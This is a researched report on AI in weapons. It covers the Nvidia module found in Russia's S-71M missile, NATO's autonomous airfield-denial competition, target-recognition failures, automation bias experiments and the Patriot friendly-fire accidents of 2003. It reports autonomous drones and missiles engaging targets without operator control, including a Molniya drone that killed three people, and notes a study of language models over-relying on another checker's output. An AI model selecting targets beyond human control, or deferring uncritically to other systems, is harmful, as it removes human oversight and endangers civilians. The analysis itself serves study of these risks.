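On 12 August 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence service announced that it had identified an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run neural networks, in Russia's S-71M missile. *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (Levytska, 2026) reports that the service said only that the part "may indicate" AI in the missile. The wreckage also contained a Chinese camera of a type used in a Russian attack drone and parts of two kinds of radar seeker, according to *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (ArmyInform, 2026).

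The missile's camera makes it more likely that the missile uses AI. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* cites analysts who think the computer probably processes the camera's images to detect targets and adjust the final approach. The article lists the missile's range as 300 km and its warhead as 250 kg. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* describes Russia's use of the same Nvidia product in the V2U, a drone that reportedly selects targets by image recognition.

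None of this shows what the computer does in the missile. It could process radar signals, or it could match camera images to a map, which would make it a navigation aid with no role in choosing the target. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers install low cost unrestricted Nvidia Jetson TX2i into hypersonic weapon* describes an older Jetson that seems to have simulated airflow rather than recognized anything. Nvidia sells the modules to students and start-ups because they suit many tasks.

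It is easy to exaggerate what a part found in a missile shows about its purpose. OECD's *Nvidia AI Microcomputer Found in New Russian Missile*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, changed "may indicate" to "strongly implies AI use in the weapon's operation". The OECD does not treat such entries as its official view. The module's age is also uncertain. Dovhaniuk's *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile* uses the Ukrainian database to date its manufacture to March 2025, while HotHardware dates its packaging to October.

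Software would be better evidence, and Ukraine says it has this for a much smaller weapon. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts believe the drone chose its final target without an operator. It had a camera but no antenna, and none of the drones flying with it sent radio signals. The data on its Jetson Orin module were not encrypted, so the experts could see stored images of the terrain and code showing which types of object it was trained to attack. These findings come from one side in a war, and the photographs in the Times show modules from other drones, but they are far stronger evidence than a chip alone.

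The drone also failed. The Insider reports that operators had sent it to a petrol station, where it was supposed to recognize propane tanks, but it exploded at a nearby building that it couldn't get round. The recognition software may have worked, since the reported error was in flying to the target. The drone had no antenna, so nobody could have called it off.

### What NATO asked for

The weapon that Russia's foreign ministry condemned in June 2026 originated in a NATO competition. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Innovation Challenge 2026-2* (2026) invited companies from member states and Ukraine to propose ways of keeping enemy airfields out of action, whether by drones, swarms or other means of delivery. Mail.ru quotes the ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, on what NATO wants.

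| Subject | Zakharova's description | NATO's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Weapons may lack "continuous human control" | They must be able to work without it when the enemy jams signals |
| Range | Effectively unlimited | More than 150 km, with no stated maximum |
| AI | Developers must use it for guidance to the target | Any technology is allowed, though NATO mentions AI-assisted target acquisition |
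| Fail-safes | Absent from the quoted remarks | Proposals earn points for human oversight, fail-safes and a way to abort |

Zakharova was right about human control and, if anything, understated her case. NATO required systems to be able to work without continuous control and excluded those that depend on an operator and have no autonomous fallback. Sputnik's *NATO Turning Ukraine Into Test Ground for Deep Strikes Into Russia* (2026), a Russian state media report, also stressed autonomy.

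However, an operator can have some control over a weapon without controlling it continuously. For example, an operator could select a runway, launch the weapon and lose contact with it over the border. NATO's terms would allow that, but they would also allow software to choose among aircraft at the airfield, because they permit "autonomous or operator-directed engagement".

The scoring made autonomous operation under jamming a pass-or-fail condition. The ability to abort was one item in a category worth 25 percent of the initial score, and a higher level of automation earned points in the same category. A proposal that demonstrated only some of the items would get one point out of five, and only a zero meant disqualification, so a company could apparently reach the ranking with a weak abort function or none. In the final round, the category that included the risk of escalation was worth 5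 percent.

NATO announced three winners of its 19th Innovation Challenge, on persistent airfield denial, in September. A Czech company, LPP Holding, won first place for an autonomous long-range strike system, according to *19th NATO Innovation Challenge Explores Persistent Airfield Denial* (2026) by JATEC, the joint NATO-Ukraine centre that helped run the competition. JATEC says that "human control remained part of those concepts", but doesn't say what an operator could still do after losing the link. Several concepts also needed more development, so these are plans rather than weapons in service.

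NATO's scenario is about tactical aircraft that attack Ukraine, but some Russian bases house bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. A model trained to find parked aircraft would need a further rule to avoid targeting those bombers, and images good enough to distinguish them from other aircraft.

### How target recognition fails in flight

Automatic target recognition software classifies objects in sensor data as particular kinds of target. In a missile, it has to find candidate objects, label them, select one and track it as the view changes. An early error is hard to undo because the missile turns towards the selected object and the others drop out of view.

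There is also little time between recognizing a target and reaching it. If a seeker can recognize a vehicle from 5 km away, a missile travelling at 250 metres a second will reach it in 20 seconds. At five times the speed of sound, the missile will take about three seconds.

Decoys work because a seeker measures only a few features. A heater can imitate a warm engine, and a metal reflector can return as strong a radar echo as a ship. Decoys also fool people. In 2022 Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least 10 Russian cruise missiles. Russian drones had spotted the copies and sent back their positions, so the error happened before launch. A seeker that compared heat, shape and radar echo might have rejected a wooden launcher, but only if its designers had planned for such decoys.

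Bad weather reduces the information that sensors collect. Fog and thick cloud weaken infrared light, and rain can cool a vehicle until it looks much like the road. Snow hides the edges that a model may rely on. Radar works better in bad weather but gives a less detailed picture. Combining sensors helps most when they fail under different conditions, which is also why two independent sensors help in missile warning.

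Unfamiliar scenes are a form of distribution shift. A model trained to recognize launchers in a desert may have to identify one under trees, half hidden by smoke from an earlier strike. Such scenes are common in war because the people being attacked move and cover their equipment.

Published tests of AI target recognition cover a limited range of conditions. The best-known public data set, MSTAR, contains radar images that American researchers took of military vehicles in the 1990s. Neural networks often label more than 99 percent of its test images correctly when they choose among ten types of vehicle. But the standard test uses images taken at a downward angle of 15 degrees, close to the 17 degrees of the training images. Accuracy usually falls when the angle changes more or the vehicles carry different equipment. Researchers have also found that networks can use the ground around a vehicle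 as a clue, partly because images of the same vehicle type have similar backgrounds.

Every image in the standard test also shows one of the ten vehicles, so the test has no "none of these" option. A missile searching a real road would mostly encounter other objects. Suppose it passes one launcher and 200 civilian lorries, recognizes the launcher 99 percent of the time and mistakes 1 percent of the lorries for launchers. It would report about two false launchers for every real one. Developers can measure this by counting false detections per square kilometre of ordinary landscape, but armed forces rarely publish these figures for their seekers.

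### Losing the link

Some missiles can receive new instructions in flight. For example, operators can redirect newer Tomahawks by satellite link. Unless jamming cuts the link, they can act on information that arrives after launch, such as a report that civilians have entered a building.

Losing the link also makes a moving target harder to recognise. If a missile needs 30 minutes to reach a ship moving at 55 km an hour, the ship could end up anywhere in a circle with a radius of about 27 km, or some 2,400 square kilometres. An update five minutes before arrival shrinks the circle to about 66 square kilometres. If the software made one false detection per 1,000 square kilometres, a rate invented for illustration, searching the whole circle would produce 2.4 false detections without the update and 0.07 with it, a 36-fold difference.

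A command link also creates a risk, because an enemy who learned to imitate its commands could divert or disable the missiles. This is one reason the United States has not given its nuclear intercontinental missiles a command that would destroy them in flight. Designers of autonomous conventional missiles face a similar choice with lower stakes, and NATO's competition rewarded both an abort function and secure command links.

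### Better recognition and an abort rule

Supporters of on-board AI can reply that a missile without image recognition cannot detect that its target file is out of date. A missile with a good camera and a trained model could compare the scene with the target file and break off the attack if they don't match, even after the link fails and no person can help.

By default, the missile could attack unless it sees something forbidden, such as a school bus, or attack only if it positively recognizes the target. The second default prevents more wrong hits but wastes more missiles. Suppose 20 of 1,000 missiles are heading for the wrong object, and the software stops 80 percent of those and, by mistake, 5 percent of the others. It would prevent 16 wrong hits, let four through and waste 49 correctly aimed missiles. A commander may accept that tradeoff near a nuclear base but not in a battle where missiles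 are scarce. A related, long-standing rule in the Pentagon's directive 3000.09 allows semi-autonomous weapons that lose contact to attack only targets a person has already selected.

The check is also limited by the information the missile carries. At Minab, a camera that compared the building with an old picture of it might have found a good match and confirmed the error. To catch the error, the missile would have needed a model that could recognize a playground, or a recent map that marked the school. Planners with such a map could have corrected the file before launch, with more time and better tools than a missile has in its last 20 seconds.

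Aborting a flight is harder than cancelling a launch because the missile has to come down somewhere. It can dive into the sea or an empty area if it has enough fuel and can determine its position. It can also keep its warhead from exploding, though the impact may still kill people. Near nuclear weapons, an abort rule mainly helps prevent the missile from hitting the wrong object. It does much less to limit the other side's reaction, because the missile has already appeared on that side's radar by then.

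## Automation bias in experiments

Officials who spoke to Bloomberg about the strike on the school in Minab said some staff had expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. They have studied it in laboratories since the 1990s. Their experiments measure *c*, the share of errors that people catch, in the formula *n* × *p* × (1 − *c*).

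Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses an event because the machine gives no warning. For example, a radar operator might overlook a missile on his screen because the software hasn't flagged it. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, a planner might approve a target the software has labeled "naval barracks" even though a recent photograph in the file shows a playground.

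Omissions are harder to prevent than errors from following wrong advice. A person can catch wrong advice by checking the evidence each time the machine gives advice, but to catch a silent failure they have to keep watching everything, which is the work the machine was supposed to take over.

A person who follows a machine's wrong advice is not necessarily biased. If the machine is right more often than the person, and the person has no other information, accepting its advice is sensible. A good experiment therefore gives participants some way to find out that the machine is wrong.

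### Monitoring with an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the classic experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty student volunteers took part, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA that appears to describe the same experiment.

Each student flew eight short simulated flights alone. The main task was to keep a symbol over a moving target with a joystick. The students also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 such events. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced the events and gave instructions for responding. It was correct for 88 events, missed six and gave wrong instructions for six. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could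 fail and told them that the gauges and the map were always correct.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" is calculated from the other figures in its column.) Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it did not report, while students without it missed 3 percent. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed them 65 percent of the time, and almost a quarter of these students followed all six.

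Students with the aid did better overall in the 1999 experiment. According to the article's abstract, the students without it outperformed them, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Students with the aid gained about eleven correct responses where it was right and lost about six where it failed. The aid would have done more harm than good if each error it caused were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as each error it prevented. With missiles, the difference in harm could be far larger. An aid could improve thousands of routine target files, let one nuclear warhead store through, and still look excellent in a count of errors.

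### Why people stop checking

One proposed cause of automation bias is that trusting the software saves effort. Suppose a target file takes ten minutes to check and the software makes one serious error in 1,000 files. An analyst who checks every file would work for about 167 hours to find one error. On any given day, skipping the checks would save a lot of time and almost certainly do no harm. The analyst may also never learn that a file was wrong, and so see no reason to start checking again.

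More reliable automation can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review of earlier experiments, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. People who see a machine fail now and then have a reason to keep checking it.

Another cause is diffused responsibility, the feeling that the job now belongs partly to the machine. In Skitka's experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). However, only 39 people answered these questions, all after the flights, so some may have blamed the aid for mistakes they had already made.

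The evidence on workload is mixed. Students with the aid found the task just as difficult as those without it, said they had tried just as hard, and were no better with the joystick. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct first judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. Time pressure left that rate unchanged but made the resulting errors larger. The 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right, so the rate for wrong advice alone must be higher. Right advice corrected a wrong first judgement only 29 times.

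A person who follows wrong advice may have never looked at the other evidence, seen it and discounted it, or looked at it without taking it in. It can be hard to find out afterwards which happened. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found that they tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. An officer could likewise be sincere but wrong in saying after an accident that the radar agreed with the computer.

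### Redirecting Tomahawk missiles

The experiment closest to a long-range missile system dates from the early 2000s, when the US Navy was developing a Tomahawk that operators could redirect in flight. The Navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike. If a new target appeared, such as an air defence launcher that had just switched on its radar, an operator would have to decide quickly which missile to redirect to it. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain asked how much of this decision a computer should make.

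In one experiment, 64 engineering students each had about an hour and a half of training and passed a quiz on the display. They worked from a printed table that listed the missiles able to reach a new target and the time left to redirect each one. Every student solved two problems, one with the table alone and one with circles that showed how highly a computer ranked each missile. For half of the students, the computer's first choice was wrong because its formula could not take into account a piece of intelligence that the students had in front of them.

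The rankings made the students significantly faster whether or not the computer's first choice was right, so speed was a poor sign of whether the aid was helping. Accuracy did not differ significantly with and without the rankings, but the students made significantly more mistakes when the first choice was wrong than when it was right.

The test was small, used paper instead of a screen, and gave each person two decisions. The students who saw a wrong ranking may also have had a harder problem, because they had to weigh an extra piece of intelligence. Cummings and Guerlain say their test does not establish cause and effect. The computer used a fixed formula rather than a trained model, and nobody had to judge whether the new target was genuine.

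The result nevertheless changed the design. In the next prototype, the computer still found every missile that could reach the target, a tedious search with clear rules, but it no longer ranked them. Cummings and Guerlain also describe an experiment on icing in flight, in which pilots with a computer aid did better than pilots without one when its advice was right and worse when it was wrong. The researchers who ran it recommended that aids show pilots the state of the aircraft without recommending what to do about it, unless the aids are perfectly reliable.

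### AI advice, the public and army cadets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, others that it was still in training. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

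Reliance on AI rose and then fell as people's knowledge and experience of it increased. Participants with the least background changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. The differences are modest, though, and a changed answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, because much of the advice was right.

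In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were no older than 25. When the AI was wrong, the predicted chance of switching to its answer was 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group. The study also gives lower rates of 3.9 and 9.0 percent, which apparently count every easy round with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

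The figures of 8.3 and 18.2 percent probably understate the effect, because only people whose first answer was right could switch to a wrong one. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent. If their first answers in the experiment were about as good, wrong advice overturned roughly 11 percent of the cadets' correct answers and 35 percent of the public's. In practice, the public did little better than guessing between two options, and it is reasonable for someone who is guessing to listen to advice. But the difference between the groups remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores.

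The researchers suggest that training may explain the cadets' better results, but they did not test this directly. The cadets were volunteers who earned a few bonus points in a course, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not typical of today's military.

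Intelligence analysts have received less attention. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave some of their 30 participants an AI tool for analyzing 50 media articles. A sample this small can show whether a tool is useful, but not how often analysts would accept a rare error.

### When people reject good advice

People also make the opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion. They reject a machine's advice and rely on their own judgement even when the evidence favors the machine. They often do this after seeing the machine fail. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people distrust a system more after a failure, even if it is normally very reliable.

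The best military evidence on automation bias comes from a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close copy of a real AI targeting aid (abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). The study found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, despite widespread fears of automation bias.

This finding seriously challenges the idea that soldiers approve every recommendation they see on a screen, because the sample was large and the tool was realistic. It is harder to judge how well the participants decided, because a soldier who rejects a strike that would kill many civilians may be applying the law correctly, however accurate the machine is. The finding also contrasts with the accounts of Israeli officers who told Yuval Abraham that they approved names from Lavender in about 20 seconds. Both may be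 accurate if people are less careful with a long list than with single cases.

Kahn and colleagues also report widespread aversion, with cadets rejecting correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures look too high. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice, and Kahn and colleagues count 516. Their count therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. Because the AI was right in about half of the trials, a rate of 44.4 percent would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. More likely, the figure includes many cadets who were right from the start and had no reason to switch.

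Senior officers' trust in AI appears to depend on technical, operational and oversight considerations. Lushenko (2026) found this in *AI, trust, and the war room*, a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. He measured what the officers said about hypothetical systems, and they might behave differently with a real one.

False alarms can cause a similar loss of trust. Researchers call it disuse when people stop using an aid they should use, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms are often the cause. An operator who has investigated hundreds of alarms without finding an attack has correctly learned that the next one is probably false. Suppose he gradually comes to look closely at only one alarm in five. He saves 80 percent of the work, but if an alarm signals a real attack, there is an 80 percent chance that he won't look closely at it.

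People come to doubt a machine's warnings after many false alarms, and they rely less on the absence of a warning after missed detections. Designers of missile warning systems set the threshold low to avoid missing an attack, so operators mostly learn to doubt warnings. An AI filter that removes most false alarms should make it easier for operators to take the remaining alarms seriously, but it might also make them too trusting. Real missiles would still be rare among the tracks left by Northrop's filter, but an operator who suddenly sees far fewer alarms could easily overestimate how many are real.

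### What reduces the bias

In a second experiment for NASA, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. One group received ordinary training and learned that they could check the computer's instructions, another learned that they must check, and a third learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. On average, the groups followed 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six wrong instructions. Explaining both kinds of error reduced errors of commission by about a third compared with ordinary training, while an order to check had no reliable effect. None of the training reduced errors of omission.

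Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to each instruction. Neither this prompt nor a second crew member made a difference. The second person also had arithmetic problems to solve, and a partner with nothing else to do might have caught more errors. But two people who rely on the same machine are not independent checks, much as two sensors are not independent if they share a computer.

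Asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice works better, and *Trusting the Tool* reports that it reduces over-reliance. The aircraft and tumor experiments all collected a first answer before showing advice, which may partly explain why participants followed wrong advice much less often than Skitka's students did. If so, the lower rates would not apply to an analyst who sees the software's label first. In targeting, this method would require an analyst to classify a building from recent images before seeing its database entry. That would take extra time for every file, so commanders might reserve it for targets near schools or suspected nuclear sites.

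*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. At Minab, for example, software could have explained that the building stood on the land of a military compound and matched an existing entry, which would have sounded convincing but not helped a reviewer. The date of the latest image would have been more useful, because a reviewer can see at once that a seven-year-old image is too old.

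In the Israeli experiments, explanations reduced people's aversion to the machine's recommendations and led them to consider the recommendations more thoughtfully. Less aversion means fewer errors if the advice is mostly good, but when the advice is wrong, a persuasive explanation makes people less likely to doubt it.

Showing users how reliable a system is can also help, if the information is correct. The West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when they read that it was still in training. The public barely reacted to the difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers had decided at random whether the advice was right, so the cadets were reacting sensibly to a label that had no bearing on the adviser's accuracy. A poorly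 calibrated confidence score on a missile warning screen could mislead a well-trained crew in the same way.

Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change how they performed. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Naming an officer as responsible for a strike makes it clear whom to blame, but it may do little to make that officer check the automation.

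*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained people such as pilots, and it recommends consistent design. The Tomahawk prototype is a good example of changing the design instead of the operator. It lists possible missiles without ranking them, so the operator has no recommendation to accept too quickly, although the list can still be wrong.

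A second AI could check the first one's output, but it may rely too heavily on automated output, as people do. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether language models that look for security flaws in software rely too heavily on a conventional checking program when it reports that code is safe. An armed force that replaced a tired human reviewer with a model would need to check whether the model has the same bias.

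### From the laboratory to a missile crew

Professional crews are probably better than students at noticing a machine's mistakes, but even trained crews show automation bias. Skitka reports that a parallel study of pilots working in pairs also found the bias, and the Patriot crews of 2003 showed it in war. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. A single rate for "military personnel" would therefore mean little.

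A crew's orders may influence how much it relies on an algorithm more than its psychology does. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. A careful officer would then rely on it too much by following the rules. Laboratory experiments usually don't test this because the participants are free to disagree with the machine.

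Automation bias is hardest to study when errors are rare. Skitka's aid failed on 12 of 100 events, and the aircraft adviser was wrong about half the time. A missile warning system might give a convincing false warning of an attack once in an officer's career. Since people check less when a machine is consistently right, the experiments may understate how often a crew would accept such an error. But a crew would have much stronger reasons to check than a student earning course credit.

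A realistic experiment would also need a very large number of trials. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 trials and people accept 8 percent of its errors, researchers would need about 375,000 trials to observe 30 accepted errors.

There is less evidence on omissions than on commissions. Kahn and colleagues could not measure omissions because every participant who could change an answer had first received advice. The comparison of 41 percent with 3 percent comes from students who used a simple computer aid in the 1990s, but it is still the clearest measurement here of the kind of error that may have occurred at Minab.

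No experiment can reproduce the stakes of a nuclear alert. The Israeli results suggest that people trust machines less when a mistake would kill many civilians, and Petrov's distrust of his new computer is an encouraging example. But distrust prevents a disaster only when the machine wrongly reports an attack. If an AI filter correctly identifies a satellite fragment as harmless and a frightened officer overrides it, algorithm aversion increases the danger.

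An armed force could measure *c* with its own crews and learn more than outsiders can. It could insert known errors, including missing warnings, into exercises and count how many the crews catch. The exercises would have to run on separate equipment, because test data on a live system caused the false alarm of November 1979.

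## The record of automated air and missile defence

Air defence software sorts radar tracks into aircraft and missiles, labels them friendly or hostile, and recommends or carries out a launch, often within seconds. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American campaign group ARI, lists the US Army's Patriot, the Navy's Aegis and the Phalanx ship gun among the weapons that have had autonomous functions for decades. These weapons fire at approaching objects rather than distant targets, but their crews have to decide whether a track on a screen is an attack, much like crews in a missile warning centre.

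Most of this software follows written rules, as the Cold War warning computers did. Its accidents are therefore most useful as evidence of how people respond when fast, usually reliable software is wrong.

### How Patriot decides to fire

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, launchers and a control station. Its computer classifies each object by its flight path and other features. The battery also sends out a coded radio signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. This is called identification friend or foe (IFF). An object that doesn't answer may be an enemy or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

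John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the Patriot system's two engagement modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, nothing launches until an operator authorizes it, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, the system fires at any track that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, has described this kind of control as "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, though a person who can only override is more usually said to be on the loop.

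A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles. Once someone authorised Safeguard to start, its computer controlled the battle. That was reasonable at the edge of space in the first minutes of a nuclear war. Patriot works much lower, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, where objects are harder to classify. Fixed rules can fail when conditions change, as trained models can.

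Early studies suggested that the Patriot's automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriots fired at Iraqi ballistic missiles in engagements too fast and complex for a person to control step by step. The Army came out of the war confident in the automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

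### The British Tornado

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals and so would have threatened the battery.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors found by the British inquiry. One was the rule for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile. The rule was based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide instead of the threat from Iraq, and it was so broad that a Tornado starting its descent fitted it.

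The battery checked for an IFF reply and got none. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded it. The inquiry thought this made the accident more likely. But if the whole transponder had lost power, the Tornado could not have replied in either code.

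The crew also had little outside information. Some of its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, and the crew could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. A fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognize the Tornado as friendly. The aircraft was following the published return procedure, which did not allow for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

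The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire at what looked like a missile heading straight for them. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. The computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited, but waiting might have killed them if the missile had been real.

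The British summary says the crew launched the missile but doesn't specify the engagement mode. CSET reports that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong classification. Such approval is a weak safeguard if the person sees only the software's classification and the lack of an IFF reply.

The American investigation emphasized the failed transponder more. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted those rules among the causes.

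### The US Navy F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. There are two accounts of how it happened.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Another battery made the same mistake seconds later. The reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The published summary did not explain why the jet looked like a much faster ballistic missile.

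In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference with the radar had caused the batteries to detect a ballistic missile that did not exist. After the Tornado accident, commanders had told units to keep their launchers on standby, so that somebody would take a second look before the automatic mode could fire. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker then searched for the missile and found the F/A-18.

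The accounts are hard to reconcile. Hawley's earlier *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) agrees with Central Command that the system misclassified the aircraft. If his later account is right, a precaution introduced after the first accident helped cause the second. In either account, the agreement between batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they used the same kind of radar and software. Several command posts had similarly relied on one computer system in 1979.

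An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation relied on hindsight. Central Command decided against any disciplinary action.

### Why the crews trusted the system

After the war, the general in charge of Army air defence training asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The laboratory's explanation began with a series of operational tests, long before the launches, which had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers had not fully fixed the problem and crew training did not cover it, so operators still believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. Meanwhile, the developers looked for technical solutions, including more artificial intelligence.

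Patriot crews trained largely through rote drills, so they could carry out a procedure quickly but had little practice in judging whether its first step was right. For 12 years their training had also concentrated on ballistic missiles, and officers' skills in tracking aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

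Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992, so his history of the accidents also vindicates him. But the Defense Science Board (2005), an expert panel that advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Both would have suited a heavy missile attack, which this war did not involve. The panel also criticized the IFF system, which had performed poorly in many exercises without anyone fixing it.

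### Two in eleven, or two in 41,000

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the 2003 war, and two of them hit friendly aircraft. Hawley gives this as an error rate of 18 percent. The other nine engagements were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, none of which caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board counts eight of the nine as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot units held their fire against six more Iraqi missiles because of where those missiles were going to land.

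The rate looks very different per flight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. The Defense Science Board estimates that there were millions of chances for a mistake, since many batteries could observe the same aircraft.

The two figures are consistent because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. In the table, Patriot is assumed to engage nine real missiles, and the rate at which it shoots down friendly aircraft varies.

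| Friendly aircraft shot down per sortie | Expected losses in 41,000 sorties | Share of engagements that hit friends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 20,500 (2003) | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 410,000 | 0.1 | 1% |

A missing IFF reply is weak evidence for the same reason. If, for illustration, 1 percent of friendly aircraft failed to reply, 41,000 sorties would include 410 friendly aircraft that did not reply, compared with nine missiles. About 98 percent of the objects that did not reply would therefore be friendly. The flight path adds evidence only if the classification rule is narrow enough to exclude a descending jet.

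Two mistakes in 11 engagements are statistically compatible with a long-run share of mistaken engagements anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. Patriots have fired far more often in later wars, but there seems to be no comparable public count of correct and mistaken engagements, so the 2003 figures can't be treated as Patriot's current error rate.

Counting friendly losses also leaves out the attacks that a system misses. In February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Congress's auditors traced the failure to a rounding error in the computer's timekeeping. After more than 100 hours of continuous operation, the error had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place. The software never presented a target, so the crew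 could not have prevented the failure by rejecting a wrong recommendation.

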